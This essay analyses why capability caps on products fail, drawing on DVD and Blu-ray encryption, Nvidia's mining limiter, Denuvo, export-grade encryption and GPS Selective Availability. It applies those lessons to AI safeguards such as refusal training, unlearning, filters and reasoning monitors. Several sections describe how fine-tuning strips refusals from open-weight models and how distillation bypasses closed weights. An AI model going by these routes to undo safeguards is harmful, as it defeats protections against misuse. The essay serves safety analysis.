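# Why capability caps rarely survive copying, and what that means for AI safety

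## What is a capability cap, and how can it end?

A capability cap is a limit that a maker or a government deliberately places on what a technology can do. For example, software firms sell basic editions of programs with some features turned off. Carmakers install equipment that doesn't work until the owner pays to activate it. AI developers train models to decline requests for help with weapons, even when the models could provide it.

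Most caps exist to make money, and when one fails the maker loses some revenue. AI developers also use caps to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and the failure of one of these caps may be irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for public download. Under what conditions does a cap last once people have their own copies of a technology, or once rivals can build the same thing? Which of the safeguards that AI developers use meet those conditions?

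### What counts as a cap

Sellers often cap a product to support their pricing. The cap changes the product itself, whereas a price only affects who gets it. For example, *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers who cap part of their output by intentionally damaging it, so that they can charge different customers different prices.

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when this pays, for a seller with market power whose damaged version costs just as much to make as the full one. Call v the most that a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) the most that the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both versions is profitable if the ratio

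(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, in the region of the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone. In words, the damage has to spoil the product more for keen buyers than for lukewarm ones. If it takes the same fraction of the value from everybody, the seller does better to offer only the full version.

So a profitable cap tends to restrict the feature that the keenest buyers want, which gives those buyers the strongest reason to get around it. Safety caps are similar. A model's refusal to explain how to make a virus deadlier affects only the few people who want the answer, some of whom are vaccine researchers.

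A patent restricts who may make or sell an invention without changing what the invention can do, so it is not a capability cap. An ordinary technical shortcoming is not a cap either, because the maker wanted the product to do more but could not achieve it.

A shortcoming and a cap can look alike from the outside. In 1991 Intel released the 486SX, a cheaper version of its 486DX processor without a working floating-point unit, the part of the chip that does fast arithmetic with fractions. According to rumour, these were DX chips whose unit had come out of the factory broken. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* doubts this because the DX had been shipping in volume since late 1989, and faulty chips would have been most common in the early months, before the SX came out. It finds another account more plausible, though impossible to confirm officially. Someone who claims to have worked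 on the chip said that the DX had always contained a mechanism for permanently disabling the unit, and that Intel used it to make the SX.

If that account is right, the SX was a capped product. A cap may end sooner than a shortcoming, because the maker usually knows how to build the uncapped version and has often built it already, while fixing a shortcoming may require solving an unsolved problem.

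### Locks and omissions

BMW gave everyday examples of both kinds of cap within about a year. In 2022 it drew many complaints by offering heated seats as a monthly subscription. DeMattia (2023) explains in *BMW Is Giving Up on Heated Seat Subscriptions Because People Hated Them* that BMW wanted to put the heating hardware into every car, because 90% of its buyers ordered heated seats anyway and a single specification made production simpler. Owners who had not ordered the option could switch it on later for a monthly fee or a single payment. This kind of cap is a lock, meaning that the product has the ability but something blocks its use.

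In September 2023 BMW's head of sales and marketing, Pieter Nota, said the company had stopped offering seat heating by subscription: "It's either in or out." According to TechCentral's *BMW backs down over subscriptions for heated seats* (2023), BMW would go back to selling the heating as optional equipment. When a car leaves the factory without heating elements, the cap is an omission. The owner has nothing to unlock and must install new parts and wiring to add the heating.

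Locks let makers sell a feature later because the hardware is already in the product, but that also makes the locks weak. The Irish Times' *Heated seats controversy highlights the perils of connected car tech* (2026) explains the theory behind the BMW scheme, which is that fitting the same hardware in every car is cheaper and selling permission to use it afterwards is more profitable. The owner therefore already has the expensive part, and only an inexpensive lock prevents them from using it. An omission costs the maker more, because it requires a second version of the product and gives up the later sale. Carmakers still use locks, and the same article reports that Audi plans to offer more of these "functions on demand".

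### Where a limit can sit

BMW sold permission to use the seat heater through the car's online connection, but the heater and the software that kept it off were both already in the customer's car, so the lock was part of the user's copy.

A limit can instead run on the maker's server. The customer sends a request and receives a result, but never possesses the system that produces it. The maker keeps control of any checks it runs there and can repair them overnight for every customer at once.

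Some limits depend on a scarce input that a user needs in addition to the technology, which makes the supplier of that input a choke point. Someone with the design for a dangerous virus, whether from an AI model or a library, still needs the DNA. Bengio and colleagues' list of defences against biological attack includes screening systems that flag dangerous genetic sequences before a customer can order them. Such screening restricts access to the DNA without changing the AI model.

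A limit can also be legal, set by a statute or a licence. BigScience released its language model BLOOM for anyone to download, under a licence that restricts what people may use it for. Nothing in the file enforces those terms, so they work only when users fear the consequences of breaking them or want to respect them.

### How a cap ends

Users may remove the limit from their own copies. McAfee describes how owners of a cheap Sharp DVD player got access to a function that Sharp had hidden under a plastic cover on the remote control.

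A cap can also stop mattering while it stays intact on every copy, because a rival offers a version without it. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, raises the worry that somebody less careful will sooner or later build an unlimited AI system that overtakes the deliberately limited ones. The guide compares such limits to slowing AI research, which is useful in the short term while people look for a better solution. It adds that this worry may be too pessimistic, since a limited system might be nearly as useful as an unlimited one, or might at least help its makers reach a more stable situation.

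Sometimes the maker withdraws the cap. BMW dropped its lock because customers hated it, and a company may also drop a limit because a competitor's product has none.

The last way a cap can end is for users to get the same result by other means, with the cap still in place. A driver with cold seats can buy a heated cushion. In AI, the capped model itself may provide the other means. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that even after developers have successfully removed harmful knowledge from a model, it may be able to reconstruct that knowledge from harmless facts and general reasoning.

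Where a limit is placed affects which of these endings are possible. Users can remove only what they hold, so they can't remove a check that runs on the maker's server, though they may still find ways to trick it. A server check also doesn't stop rivals from offering the capability without a limit, or the maker from changing its mind. A check at a choke point works better against rivals because it applies to everyone who seeks the input, whichever model or machine they used beforehand. It fails when a second supplier offers the same input without the check.

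### Weights, training and the safeguards on a model

An AI language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds to a given input. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and also change it.

The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples to suit it to a task or alter its behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests it could answer. Other people who have the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone with the weights to undo it.

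An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1. Most are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer withholds the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Bengio and colleagues count several levels of access as closed: models that outsiders cannot use at all, chatbots and image generators that people use through an app, models that customers' own software can send requests to, and services that let customers fine-tune a model. Closed weights can become open through theft or a leak, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

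Keeping a model's weights private does not stop distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A hosted service supplies those outputs to its users, so a rival can use them to train a model with similar abilities without access to the teacher's weights. Whether the student also learns the teacher's refusals depends on what its makers choose to train it on.

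The main safeguards on AI models fall into place as follows.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Kind of cap | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests that it could answer | Lock | In the weights |
| Data filtering | Leaves dangerous material out of the data before the first training | Omission | In the weights |
| Unlearning | Trains a model to lose knowledge that it has already acquired | Omission in aim, often a lock in effect | In the weights |
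| System prompt | Gives the model standing written instructions | Lock | On the server |
| Input and output filters | Uses separate programs to block harmful requests and answers | Lock | On the server |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Checks the model's written working for signs of a harmful plan | Lock | On the server |

The last three rows describe a closed model. A developer can recommend the same filters to people who download an open-weight model, but those people decide whether to run them.

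Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it, and they classify refusal training as suppression. Unlearning is harder to classify because it is meant to remove knowledge, but several of the studies they cite found traces of the supposedly lost knowledge, which could later re-emerge. Hidden and absent knowledge look the same in a test, since the model gives no answer in either case. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that knowledge is absent as an unsolved problem.

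In theory, data filtering is a cleaner way to leave an ability out of a model, but it depends on finding nearly all of the training material that gives rise to the ability. If the ability appears in the finished model anyway, the developer faces an expensive retraining.

### Limiting a model and aligning it

Bostrom's book distinguishes two ways of making an AI system safe. According to the summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site, capability control restricts what the AI can do, while motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. One method of capability control he describes is "stunting", which means limiting the system's abilities or its information. He thought it hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful.

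Motivation selection roughly corresponds to what researchers now call alignment, or getting a model to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Developers today usually pursue alignment and capability control in the same stage of training, and tend to treat capability limits as part of alignment. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the two should be separate goals. They say alignment depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They want capability control to set hard limits that apply in every context. Their example is that a model should never give anyone detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

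Separating capability control from alignment matters in practice because somebody who thinks of limits as a by-product of alignment will look for them mainly in training. Siddiqui and colleagues instead want controls on the data, the weights and the deployed system, so that each layer makes up for the failures of the others. They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. Their evidence for this is weak, because they point only to safety-trained models refusing some harmless requests. Those refusals show that safety training reduces performance, but not how much of the total loss comes from each goal.

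Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. One is that a perfectly aligned model would restrain itself and so need no separate limits. They reply that attackers know how to manipulate judgement that depends on context, so a hard backstop is still necessary. Open-weight models give a further reason to doubt the objection, because good values are stored in the weights just as refusals are, and a person who can retrain the model can change either.

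The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected to cut out one dangerous ability without harming the rest. They concede that removal may well be imperfect, but argue that making an ability harder to recover still protects against most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. This is sensible, but it falls short of their own definition, under which nobody should be able to elicit the ability even by attacking the model. A limit that is only hard to break has to be judged by how much effort breaking it takes, and for whom. They are more definite about open-weight models, where users can bypass any check in the surrounding system and fine-tuning can erode what training put in. They conclude that the most robust defence left to the developer is to control the data the model learns from.

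## What happened to limits inside products that people owned?

Film studios, a chip designer and game publishers have relied on locks inside products that people took home. Buyers could try to break these locks for as long as they liked, on machines that only they controlled. DVD encryption held for three years, its successor for less than one, and the locks on some computer games for less than a day. Some makers did not lose out, because they had needed only a delay.

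### DVD encryption

When electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996, Hollywood would not release its best films on it without copy protection, so the companies added an encryption system at the last minute, the Content Scrambling System (CSS). *Copyright and DRM*, a 2007 chapter in a book on computer security, gives two accounts of its origin. In one, the designers had two weeks, could use no more than 3,000 logic gates (the basic switches of a chip) and had to limit the key to 40 bits because of US export rules. In the other, the companies mainly wanted a patent that every maker of players would have to license, so that they could use the licence to impose further copy protection. By the time DVDs went on sale, specialists knew that CSS was weak.

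CSS was meant to let discs play only on machines whose manufacturers had signed the licence. Each manufacturer had its own secret key. Every disc stored many copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different manufacturer key, and by 1999 there were 409 manufacturer keys. A licensed player used its own key to decrypt the matching copy, then used the disc key to decrypt the film.

The companies planned to leave a manufacturer's entry off future discs if its key leaked, which would stop that manufacturer's players from playing new films. This threat was supposed to make manufacturers guard their keys. But the cipher was so weak that anyone with one key could find all the others, so leaving out a single entry would have achieved nothing. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, but a flaw in the design cut the search for a disc key to about 34 million steps. The companies couldn't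 replace the cipher either, because every player already sold had it built in and new discs had to work on those players.

The plan was also commercially unrealistic. Cutting off a large electronics company would have led to a bitter lawsuit and forced millions of honest customers to buy new players. *Copyright and DRM* predicts that governments would have responded by requiring every key on every disc.

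Linux users had the best reason to break CSS, because the industry had licensed no player software for Linux, a free operating system. As shops began to sell computers with DVD drives, these users had to break the encryption or move to Windows. The industry required the makers of Windows player software to scramble their code to make it hard for outsiders to study. That may have increased the time needed to break CSS from a few days to a few weeks.

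According to *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, the first mention of a successful break of DVD encryption appeared on a mailing list for Linux video developers on 22 September 1999. By the end of October, members of the list had published working code, shown that an attacker did not need a leaked key, and played a DVD under Linux. One break was enough to defeat the encryption for every disc and every player.

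The industry had no technical fix, so it went to court. It could use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law introduced partly with the DVD in mind, which prohibits people from bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work or distributing the means to do so. On 27 December 1999, the body that licensed CSS asked a California court for an immediate order against 72 defendants. It could name only 21 of them and identified the rest by their web addresses. The judge refused, but the industry obtained preliminary injunctions in California and New York the following month.

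An injunction binds the people it names, and by then copies of the code were on websites outside the United States. Many people also saw the orders as censorship and spread the code in protest, on T-shirts and in songs. Norwegian authorities prosecuted a teenager who had helped write one of the programs. An appeals court acquitted him in 2003, and the government decided the next year not to seek a retrial.

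The studios still did well from the DVD. Some held out for a year or two, but all of them eventually released their films on it, and by 2007 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. Copying a film was still a nuisance, because sending four gigabytes to a friend took hours over a home connection and few people had much disk space to spare. These obstacles prevented some of the copying that the studios had wanted CSS to stop, and no one could remove them by publishing a program.

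DVDs also had a regional lock. The studios divided the world into regions so that they could release a film in the United States before Europe, and a player was supposed to reject discs from other regions. Buyers preferred players that would accept any disc, so manufacturers competed to tell customers how to turn the lock off, and it failed without any help from hackers. The studios bore the losses, but they depended on the manufacturers to enforce the lock, and the manufacturers sold more players when they didn't.

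### AACS and the trouble with changing keys

The industry tried to correct these mistakes in the high-definition discs that followed, HD-DVD and Blu-ray. Their Advanced Access Content System, or AACS, used a strong standard cipher, had a published design, and let the industry shut out a single player.

Each AACS player held 256 device keys. The player used a block of data on the disc to combine them into a "processing key", which opened a key specific to that disc, which in turn opened the key to the film. If somebody extracted the keys from one player, the industry could press new discs with a block that worked for every other player. It could thus exclude one machine out of billions, whereas with CSS it would have had to exclude one manufacturer out of several hundred.

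The first break came within a year of the first discs. Daniel Vogel and Daniel Espinosa date it to 26 December 2006 in *History*, a student web page from 2007. That day, an anonymous programmer published software that could decrypt a disc for anyone who had its key. Others soon extracted keys for individual films from licensed player programs on their own computers. On 11 February 2007 somebody published a processing key that worked on all the HD-DVDs then available.

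On 16 April, the industry used its new power to cancel the keys of most software players, whose owners had to install an update before they could watch discs made after that date. By 23 May, 37 days later, a new processing key for those discs was public.

Publishers had made the attackers' work easier. The design allowed publishers to use many different processing keys, so that each leak would expose only some of the discs, but many apparently used a single key for everything. Using more keys would have limited the damage from each leak without preventing the next one, because a player has to work out a film's key to show the film, and a software player does this on a computer that its owner controls. An updated player must contain new secrets, and people who found the old ones already know roughly how to look. The old key also still opens every disc sold before the change.

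Freedom to Tinker, the blog of the computer scientist Edward Felten, compared the industry's position to a treadmill. The industry changed keys every ninety days, and attackers promptly recovered the new ones. After four generations of discs, popular programs could still decrypt them all. Each change also forced paying customers to update their software, while people with an unauthorised program only had to wait.

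Some paying customers had reason to want AACS, the encryption on HD-DVDs, gone. Felten's laboratory had bought an HD-DVD drive and discs for research, but nobody there could watch them because, as far as Felten knew, the lab owned no monitor compatible with AACS. A software company in Antigua had customers with similar problems. Instead of telling them that their equipment was incompatible, it seems to have chosen to break the encryption and sell them a player that worked. The early attackers had been individuals who exchanged messages under pseudonyms and produced rough tools, whereas this company sold a polished product. It then had the same problem as the industry, because a competitor could take its product apart and extract the secrets inside.

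Lawyers again sent threatening letters, with much the same result as in 1999. When the administrators of Digg, a link-sharing site, deleted posts containing a processing key, users revolted until the administrators gave in. AACS also included a way to mark individual copies so that the studios could trace a leaked film to its source, but *Copyright and DRM* found no sign that anyone had used it by early 2008.

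### Nvidia's mining limiter

People who broke disc encryption mostly wanted to watch or copy films, while those trying to defeat Nvidia's mining limiter stood to earn money from every hour a card ran without it.

Computers mined cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum by making huge numbers of guesses for a chance to win newly issued coins. Graphics cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for video games, were good at this. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). At the height of the graphics card shortage, miners and resellers bought new stock so quickly that other customers often had to buy second-hand at inflated prices, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*.

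Nvidia created Lite Hash Rate, a lock that slowed a graphics card down when it mined Ethereum but not when it ran a game. The company wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Nvidia introduced the lock with the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and added it to new versions of several other cards that summer.

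Nvidia was the first to defeat the mining limit on its RTX 3060 graphics card. It accidentally published a driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, that restored full mining speed. Nvidia quickly withdrew the driver. By August 2021, an independent mining program had brought limited cards up to about 70% of their full speed. For months after that, miners could use a card's whole capacity only by mining two currencies at once.

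A full bypass followed in early May 2022. The newest version of the limiter lasted slightly longer, until a mining company recovered 90% of the affected cards' full speed, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported. The limiter had held those cards to about half their full speed. The table uses the same fraction to estimate the limited speed of the other cards.

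| Card | Limiter intact (estimate) | Before the full bypass | After the bypasses of May 2022 | With Nvidia's later driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 25 MH/s | no figure | about 50 MH/s | 47 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 (12 GB) | 58 MH/s | no figure | about 104 MH/s | no figure |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 58 MH/s | 85–88 MH/s | 117 MH/s | 112 MH/s |

PC Gamer gives the RTX 3080 Ti's earlier speed as 85–88 MH/s. That is about three quarters of the full rate, so it probably reflects the partial bypass rather than the limiter at full strength. Results also varied at first, and some RTX 3060 owners said the May software did nothing for them.

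The lock attracted criminals as well as miners. Some criminals distributed malware disguised as a full unlock. The hacking group Lapsus$ tried to blackmail Nvidia by threatening to publish a bypass, but police appear to have arrested its members before they could publish it.

In the autumn of 2022 Nvidia removed the limiter. Users who installed the driver that added support for its new RTX 4090 found that their older cards mined at full speed with ordinary software. Mining had become far less profitable after Ethereum stopped using it that September, and Nvidia, once short of the older cards, now had too many. Digital Trends could not tell whether the company hoped to sell some of them to the remaining miners or was just removing something obsolete.

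The delay must have discouraged some purchases. The limiter worked as designed for about six months and partially for another nine. By the time miners had a full bypass, Ethereum mining had only about four months left, so for most of the period that mattered, a limited card was worth less to a miner than an unlimited one.

It is much harder to say whether gamers got more cards. Miners could still buy Nvidia's top model, the RTX 3090, which never had the limiter. After August 2021 they lost only about 30% of a limited card's income, which may not have deterred them while coin prices were high. Supplies and prices had improved by May 2022, but Tom's Hardware linked this to falling cryptocurrency values. A fair test would compare similar markets with and without a working limiter, but Nvidia sold the same cards everywhere.

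### Denuvo and the value of twelve weeks

Computer games come closer to such a test, because pirates defeat the protection on some games much sooner than on others.

Software companies learned in the 1980s that copy protection on a personal computer doesn't last. Hobbyists removed it for fun and competed to post an unprotected version online soon after a program's launch. Even paying customers often preferred these versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable. By the end of the decade, most sellers of business software had stopped relying mainly on technical protection.

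Since 2014, the Austrian company Denuvo has sold game publishers less ambitious protection, meant to keep pirates out long enough to preserve a game's early sales. Its software ties each copy to the buyer's computer and mixes its checks into the game's code, so crackers (people who remove such protection) traditionally had to work on each game separately. Sometimes the software has failed to protect even early sales. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* that crackers were regularly beating it within a day. The company responded with new variants, each of which could force crackers to start over.

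William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital, tried to measure what the protection was worth. His study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, covers 86 games released with Denuvo on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he estimated revenue from proxies.

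Simply comparing sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. If crackers went after the most popular games first, those games might outsell the others despite the piracy, which would hide the harm. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted how soon a game would be cracked. TechSpot reports that popularity, price, genre and style of play made no apparent difference. Once crackers took an interest in a game, the timing of the crack appeared random. Volckmann could then treat an early crack as close to random and attribute the later gap in revenue to piracy.

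The loss depended heavily on the date, as WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) sets out:

| When crackers beat the protection | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

Sales of a new game are highest at the start, so a late crack puts little revenue at risk. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that the weekly gap between cracked and uncracked games also narrowed with time. If piracy had displaced the same share of sales every week, the fall from 20% to 5% would mean that a typical game had earned about three quarters of its revenue by week six. Across the sample, Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average, with a median of 20%.

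The study covers only 86 games, crackers may choose their targets for reasons that Volckmann did not measure, and errors in the revenue proxies could distort the size of the loss. But the central finding, that early protection is worth much more than late protection, fits what publishers do. Ubisoft, EA, Square Enix and others have removed Denuvo from games some months after release. Volckmann thinks publishers could remove it after twelve weeks at almost no cost, and might win over some of the players who dislike it. Those players complain that it can slow a game down, so a publisher who keeps it too long annoys paying customers while preventing very little piracy.

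### Denuvo in 2026

Volckmann's data end before the crackers changed their methods. At the end of 2025 pirates created a general bypass that gave Denuvo's checks passing answers instead of removing the protection from a game, so they no longer had to start again with every title. In early 2026 they used it to crack games on the day of release, as Ernesto Van der Sar recounts in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

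By Volckmann's figures, a publisher loses about a fifth of a game's revenue if the game is cracked on release day. The general bypass may cost publishers less, because users must turn off some Windows security features and trust a stranger's software with deep access to their computer. Many pirates were unwilling to do this and waited for voices38, an anonymous cracker who still removed the checks from one game at a time.

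This slower method was speeding up too. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reported that crackers had broken the protection on six well-known games in about a day in early September. Most were old enough that this mattered little, and one, *Mortal Kombat 1*, dated from 2023. Newer games were a bigger worry for publishers. Capcom's *Pragmata* had been cracked after only a month, and a *Lego Batman* game almost as soon as it went on sale.

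Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California on 14 September 2026 for releasing cracks for 26 games. It does not own the copyright in any of the games, so it could not sue for ordinary infringement. But the DMCA lets anyone harmed by a circumvention sue, and Denuvo argues that cracks damage its entire business of selling protection. It asked for damages and an order that would also cover games not yet made. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) quotes voices38's reply: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

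The lawsuit seems to have frightened people Denuvo had not sued. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind the general bypass closed two weeks later, after a member mentioned legal action as a concern. The software the group had already released did not disappear, and other crackers carried on.

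Denuvo has had less success with the defendant. In October the court let it demand account records from three companies. Van der Sar describes the outcome in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. The chat service Discord had no email address, phone number or IP address on file, and the discussion site Reddit refused to hand over anything. Valve, which runs Steam, supplied records for seven accounts, each with a different email address, and their payment or login details pointed to at least five countries. In November Denuvo asked for another 90 days to find the cracker, who had released a new crack a few days earlier.

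Winning a judgment would still make it easier for the company to have accounts and download links removed, and could deter people who are less careful about hiding. Both effects may give a publisher some of those valuable early weeks.

### When a delay is enough

A publisher who pays for Denuvo can expect crackers to break it eventually and still profit from using it, because it only has to hold until most of the sales are made. Nvidia's mining limiter had to last until mining stopped being profitable, and it came fairly close, although people could partly bypass it for much of that time. Film studios needed protection for much longer because they keep selling old films for decades, but their encryption worked for only three years.

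A limit on a dangerous ability has no natural end date of this kind. Instructions for making a virus deadlier would be as useful to a terrorist in the thirteenth week as in the first. A delay is worth having only if other people use the time, for instance to develop a vaccine or repair the software an attacker would target. Partial success is also worth less for a safety cap than for a game's copy protection. A game that pirates crack in week six still earns about 95% of its revenue, but a single person who gets past a safety cap may be enough to cause the disaster the cap was meant to prevent.

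Anyone who plans around a delay also needs to know roughly how long it will be. Volckmann had eight years of data on one company's locks but found no feature of a game that predicted whether its protection would last a day or a year. A publisher can tolerate this uncertainty by spreading the risk over many releases, but an AI developer who releases the weights of a dangerous model cannot average out the result.

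## What happened to limits that rivals could build around?

Users broke the locks on discs, graphics cards and games by attacking the copies they held. Other limits stopped working because buyers could get an unrestricted version from another supplier. This happened to US government limits on encryption software, satellite navigation, satellite photographs and AI chips. The government set all four limits for national security reasons, which makes them a closer match for AI safety caps than copy protection is.

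### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A longer key takes an eavesdropper more guesses to find. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, before 1996 the US government put encryption with keys longer than 40 bits on the same export list as weapons. It wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. American firms therefore often sold a strong version of a program at home and a weak "export-grade" version abroad.

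A group of ordinary computers can try every possible 40-bit key, the length DVD encryption also used. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to do this for a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours in a public contest.

By then the government had moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department and begun to allow 56-bit keys for firms that submitted a plan for products with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, still found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost it less than $250,000.

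Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 of them used strong methods such as Triple DES, which applies the 56-bit standard three times, or IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. On average, the foreign products were about as good as the American ones.

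Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the export rules, paid for part of this survey. The researchers counted products rather than sales, so a program nobody bought counted as much as a bestseller. They also summarise an earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels claimed. But according to the same study, customers couldn't measure the strength of encryption and sometimes chose the foreign product because of its label.

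The German company Brokat used the rules to get established. It barely existed in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and four years later it had half of the European market. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had gone on to sell the banks other software. The American firms had lost that business as well because of one feature. According to the government advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, key recovery did further damage, because foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that every American product had a back door.

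A bill before the U.S. Senate in 1999 would have allowed companies to export strong encryption whenever foreign products already offered the same strength. It passed committee but went no further (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*). The government then relaxed the rules itself. Regulations of 14 January 2000 allowed companies to export strong encryption after a product review and required them to report on their exports afterwards (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). The government kept the power to examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

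Foreign competition was only one of the pressures behind this change. A federal court had ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and online shopping needed encryption that worked across borders. American programmers had also undermined the limit. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had made strong encryption available on the internet in 1991, and people abroad could copy it as easily as Americans could.

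The old limit went on causing harm long after the government dropped it. Many web servers and browsers kept the code for export-grade connections, which nobody needed any more. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick a server into offering an export-grade key of 512 bits (this type of key has to be much longer than the 40-bit type to give the same protection). Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the weak key they had not asked for. The attacker could then break it with about $100 of rented computing time. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

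Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys. This one exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, and about 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The cap, which the government had designed to expose foreigners' messages, was exposing Americans' messages fifteen years after its removal.

### Selective Availability

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a tiny clock error can make the calculated position wrong by many metres.

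The designers of GPS expected the open civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted military one to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed that the civilian signal was nearly as good as the military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended holding civilians to between 300 and 500 metres, and the government eventually settled on 100. It imposed this limit through what it called Selective Availability. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), from 25 March 1990 the satellites deliberately varied the time on their clocks, and they could also broadcast slightly false data about their orbits. Military receivers held keys that let them remove both errors.

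Civilian users found a way to correct the errors without keys. An operator sets up a station with a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot. The receiver uses the signal to measure its distance from each satellite, then subtracts the true distance to find the error. The station broadcasts that error by radio, and other receivers in the area subtract it from their measurements. A false clock reading affects every receiver equally, so the correction removes it. False orbit data is harder to correct far from the station, but networks of stations could deal with that too.

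Varying the clocks did make corrections more expensive. If a satellite's clock runs fast or slow by a fraction Δf/f, then after t seconds a correction is out of date by

error = c × (Δf/f) × t

where c is the speed of light. The National Research Council put the natural drift of the clocks at 5 × 10⁻¹³, which means that a correction would stay good to 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes. With Selective Availability on, the clocks wandered much faster and stations had to send new corrections far more often. They had enough radio capacity to do it. By 1995 commercial services offered accuracy of nearly one metre in most of the world's populated areas, far better than the uncorrected signal would have been without any deliberate error. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building correction networks of their own, so one part of the US government was spending money to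 undo the work of another.

Russia offered a second way around the limit. Its GLONASS satellites broadcast an open signal about as accurate as undegraded civilian GPS.

The Pentagon still defended Selective Availability, saying that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, because corrections take more effort and skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also operate a correction station. These stations were cheap and hard to find, and took less than an hour to install. The committee was probably right about armies. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for people with little skill, because even a small extra step may stop them. This group includes some of the people AI developers worry about. But the committee also argued that an error of 100 metres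 makes little difference to such people if they want to spread terror in a city.

The cap also hurt American troops. The government switched it off during the Gulf War and the first phase of operations in Haiti because it hadn't supplied troops with enough of the military receivers that could remove the error. The committee recommended turning the error down to zero at once and jamming the signals in war zones instead, which it thought might also forestall rival satellite systems. Ramon Lopez, reporting on the study for FlightGlobal, quoted its warning that the cap "sustains foreign doubts" about relying on GPS.

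The government waited another five years. President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced on 1 May that the degradation would end at midnight. He had earlier promised to end it by 2006. He cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and the minimal effects on national security predicted in threat assessments. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals to an enemy in one region, whereas Selective Availability could only degrade the signal worldwide.

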